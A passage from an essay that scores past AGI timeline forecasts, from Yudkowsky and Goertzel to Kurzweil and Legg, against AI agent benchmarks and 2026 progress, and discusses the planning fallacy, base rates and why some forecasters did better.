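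Paid work is closer to what OpenAI's charter describes. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra fell short on roughly four projects in five, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most valuable work. But freelance projects are only part of the economy, and scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so they may soon pass 50%.

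OpenAI has also measured its agents on its own research. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. A second installment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

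These tasks are much shorter than METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks and forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what AI does in real work. He estimated METR's measure for September's best models from their scores on other tests, and got 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

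Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and if 15% are, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. His 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation. But the gap is still large in the measured figures. METR's own 80% horizon had already passed three hours in April, at least fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes. An agent that needs checking after a quarter of an hour can be extremely useful, but it is not yet the autonomous worker the founders of 2005 had in mind.

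### The forecasts side by side

How the forecasts score depends heavily on the definition of AGI. If AGI is loosely defined as one system that does a broad range of intellectual work about as well as people do, it arrived in September 2026, as Brockman suggested. The DeepMind Institute's stricter definition requires a system to have every cognitive ability of the brain, and no such system exists yet.

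| Forecast | Years covered | Condition | Design assumed | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | None | Seed AI | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hawkins, 2004 | Prototypes in a few years, a booming industry by about 2014 | Enough people working on it | One algorithm for the whole cortex | Right about the boom, wrong about the method | Same |
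| Kurzweil, 2005 | Turing test by 2029 | None | Software based on studies of the brain | On course, by another route | Open |
| Goertzel, December 2005 | Late 2008 to late 2013, if money came at once | Funding, a brilliant team, a good design | Novamente | Untested | Untested |
| Voss, 2006 | 2009–2012, or 2016 at the latest | None | One network with a few general abilities | Wrong | Wrong |
| AGI-09 median, 2009 | Turing test: 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 | None | Probably a mixture | Too late | Open |
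| Legg, 2009 | 2018–2036, with even odds by the end of 2026 | None | None in particular | Very good | Open |
| Goertzel, 2024 | 2027–2032 | None | Anyone's | A few months too late | Open |

The choice of definition doesn't help Yudkowsky or Voss. Even if AGI arrived with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, both men's forecasts had expired by then. Hawkins is hard to score because he never promised a machine that could do everything people do. Calling Kurzweil's forecast "on course" is generous, since he named a particular test and not AGI in general.

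Legg comes out best, partly because he gave a whole curve of probabilities. If someone predicts AGI by December 31, 2026, and it arrives two weeks later, a simple right-or-wrong score counts the forecast as wrong, the same as one that missed by fifty years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this a close-call counterfactual and point out that a forecast with a probability for every date avoids the problem. But a curve as wide as Legg's is also harder to prove wrong. If AGI in the strict sense arrives any time up to 2036, his 90% range will have included the date.

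Changing the definition can move a forecast much further than new evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines automating all human labor. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but few people would expect that to take another 69 years, so respondents were probably relying partly on intuition.

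### Forecasts whose condition never came true

Goertzel's 2005 forecast is what Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call a plan, a claim that anyone who carries out a certain project will succeed. They regard plans as legitimate predictions because believing one changes what a person expects to happen. They note that each condition added to a prediction makes it more likely to be true, but the prediction then rules out fewer possible futures.

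A bookmaker would simply return the stakes on a bet whose condition failed, and "untested" amounts to the same thing. But something can still be learned. Suppose that in 2005 an optimist gave Novamente an 80% chance of success if funded and only a 10% chance of getting the money. The chance of AGI from Novamente by 2013 was then

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8%.

A complete skeptic would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2013 at 0%, and the optimist put it at 8%, so AGI's absence that year barely distinguished between them. Conditional forecasts are hard to refute for this reason, even when the forecaster is sincere.

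Partial tests are more informative, and Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, was one. Imagine an investor who at first gives the general approach even odds of being sound. She thinks a sound approach would have produced something striking at Webmind 40% of the time, and an unsound one 5% of the time. Webmind produced nothing striking, so by Bayes's theorem the chance that the approach is sound falls to

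(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

A second disappointment of the same size, possibly SingularityNET, would lower the estimate to about 29%. The inputs are invented, and Goertzel would choose more favorable ones. But an investor who reasons this way can lower her estimate gradually without deciding whether anyone ever fully met the condition.

DeepMind and OpenAI offer a rougher check on Goertzel's eight-year estimate. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in December 2015, both with small teams and soon with far more money than Goertzel had asked for. Neither had built AGI after eight years. OpenAI took nearly eleven years to reach the model Brockman was talking about, and by then it was no longer a small team. Both used designs quite unlike Novamente, so their records can't show that Goertzel's would have failed, but they make eight years look optimistic even for a talented,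 well-funded team.

### Three to eight years

In November 1970 Brad Darrach wrote an article for *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot in California. He quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him.

The line still appears in collections of failed predictions, including The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. The site is a poor source for exact wording, and it also attributes to Kurzweil a prediction that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019, although he had been giving 2029 as his date since 1999. The quotation is better evidence of what a popular magazine would print in 1970 than of what Minsky believed.

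In both 2005 and 2024, Goertzel forecast that AGI was three to eight years away. This interval is attractive because it is too far off for anyone to demand results now but soon enough to interest an investor. The forecast may well be right this time, but someone who repeats the same interval for long enough will eventually be right without knowing when AGI will arrive. If someone had made this forecast once a year from 1970 through 2027 and AGI arrived in 2028, only 6 of the 58 forecasts would be correct, those made from 2020 to 2025.

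Goertzel's case is not quite that bad, because new evidence gave him better reasons in 2024 than he had in 2005, even though the numbers hadn't changed. Language models had improved enormously, and many people who had never made such forecasts were giving similar dates.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. To compare these dates, Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year that a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts.

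Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future. One explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death, which gives the theory little support.

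Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts gave nearly the same pattern of dates, came from a mistake in reading the spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had taken to separate experts from everyone else actually recorded what kind of argument each prediction relied on, so the database can't show whether expertise helped.

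They had also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the rest, and suggested that newer ones might suffer from the same errors. But long forecasts had little chance of being among the failures, since a prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 47 years away. The method also discards the conditions attached to forecasts, so Goertzel's three to eight years would become "2010", with no mention of money.

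The paper's more basic argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People learn to judge things well when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody forecasting AGI had that feedback because nobody had ever seen one arrive. Disagreement among experts was also evidence that the forecasts were unreliable, since gaps of fifty years were common and most of the experts had to be badly wrong.

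A forecast that fits the 16-to-25-year pattern can be psychologically convenient and still turn out to be right. Of the mid-2000s forecasts, the ones that look best today are Kurzweil's, with a wait of 24 years, and Legg's, with a wait of about 17, both within the suspicious range. Goertzel and Voss gave much shorter waits and did poorly.

### Why planners are optimistic

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students guessed about 34 days, or about 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They actually took about 56 days on average.

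The planning fallacy comes from adding up the time each step of a plan should take, which leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of. The usual remedy is the outside view, which means setting the details aside and asking how long similar projects took. Daniel Kahneman, who helped to name the fallacy, liked to illustrate it with a group he had joined to write a school curriculum. Its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to need about two years, but the work took eight. Just after they made their estimates, Kahneman had asked the expert about other groups at the same stage, and he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

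Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, cite evidence that the outside view improves forecasts in at least some fields. Applying it to AGI in 2005 was difficult, because there were no finished projects to average. An outsider could only count failures. A simple rule for this, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century, gives the next attempt a chance of

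1 / (n + 2)

after n failures and no successes. Counting the General Problem Solver, Cyc, Soar, ACT-R and Webmind as five attempts that had not produced AGI, the next project had a chance of 1/7, or about 14%. Somebody who counted more attempts would get less. The figure is crude, but it would have been a better starting point than the founders' confidence in their own designs.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and insight explains more of what went wrong. Grind is a lot of work of a known kind, and outsiders can predict fairly well when a project that needs only grind will be finished. Projects that need an insight nobody has had are very hard to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved, for which mathematicians rarely tried to predict a solution date. A forecast that assumes only grind remains is therefore only as reliable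 as the argument that no insight is missing.

Goertzel and Voss both believed that the main ideas for AGI already existed, so they treated the remaining work as laborious engineering. But the transformer, on which today's systems depend, did not appear until 2017. After that, much of the remaining work was laborious engineering, and the scaling laws made it fairly predictable. There may be other designs that don't require such an invention, but nobody has produced one.

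### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. What they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

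| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
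| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

The most striking estimate, in the last row, came in December 2024 from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The event happened within two years, about 28 years earlier than they had estimated. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Like the founders of 2005, these forecasters were trying to predict when an insight would come, but they expected it too late rather than too early.

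Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. He came to see a seemingly trivial rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered wild, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

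Todd's results are persuasive about what happened, but they cover only a short period and the questions were not independent. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, everyone's forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so the misses in his table are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Naam, who looks at work inside companies instead of benchmarks, thinks *AI 2027* was far too optimistic about how long a task AI can handle.

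Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she said her forecast was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. Its new tasks differ from the old ones, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her January estimate looks fairly accurate.

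The same reversal appears over longer periods. The next table compares how long people expected to wait for AGI with how long they would have waited if AGI, under the loose definition, arrived in September 2026.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | 7–9 years | 25 years | About 3 to 4 times too short |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 24 years | 21 years | Slightly too long |
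| Voss, 2006 | 3–6 years | 20 years | About 3 to 7 times too short |
| AGI-09 median, 2009 | 31 years | 17 years | Nearly twice too long |
| Legg, 2009 | 17 years | 17 years | None |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 41 years | 7 years | About 6 times too long |

The bottom row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 300 researchers and got a halfway date of 2060. They asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. No machine does this yet, so the size of the error depends partly on the definition. If it happens in 2032, the wait the researchers predicted will still have been about three times the actual one. In 2012, mainstream caution looked much wiser than Voss's optimism, but the difference now seems smaller.

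### What the accurate forecasters had in common

Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts differed from those of Goertzel, Voss and Yudkowsky in several ways. They did not depend on the forecaster's own project succeeding, they started from the growth of computing power, and they left at least fifteen years for somebody to find the software. Any of these differences might explain their success, but it is impossible to tell which from these cases.

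Growth in computing probably doesn't fully explain how the forecasts fared, even though language models need so much of it. Hans Moravec, whose figures for the retina Kurzweil used, reasoned in much the same way, yet according to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions he expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasts of this kind for not addressing whether AI also needed new insights. Kurzweil did add a decade for software, but he had little basis for choosing ten years over five or thirty.

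Good credentials and a careful plan are not reliable signs of an accurate forecast either. Armstrong and colleagues compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1960s. They wrote that the scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard, but the scientists were wildly wrong, and many of Dreyfus's criticisms proved correct. When volunteers checked the predictions Kurzweil had published in 1999, he did surprisingly well, but his own assessment of his record was very inaccurate.

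Arithmetic shows how little five forecasters can prove. Suppose two of the five are right, purely by luck. There are ten possible pairs, so the chance that the lucky pair is exactly the two who had no project of their own is 1 in 10. That might seem mildly impressive. But somebody looking for an explanation afterward can try many features, such as age, nationality, training or the use of hardware trends. If seven independent features each have a 1 in 10 chance of matching, the chance that at least one does is

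1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

Kurzweil and Legg also used overlapping arguments, so their forecasts count as closer to one success than two. Under the strict definition, neither has succeeded yet. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust.

The case against relying on a founder's estimate of their own project is stronger than this small sample suggests, because studies of theses, curricula and other ordinary work also support it. The evidence for the other conclusions is thin. A forecaster in 2005 who noticed that computing was getting cheaper, doubted every particular design and guessed twenty years would have done well, but so few people did this that nobody can say how much of their success was skill.
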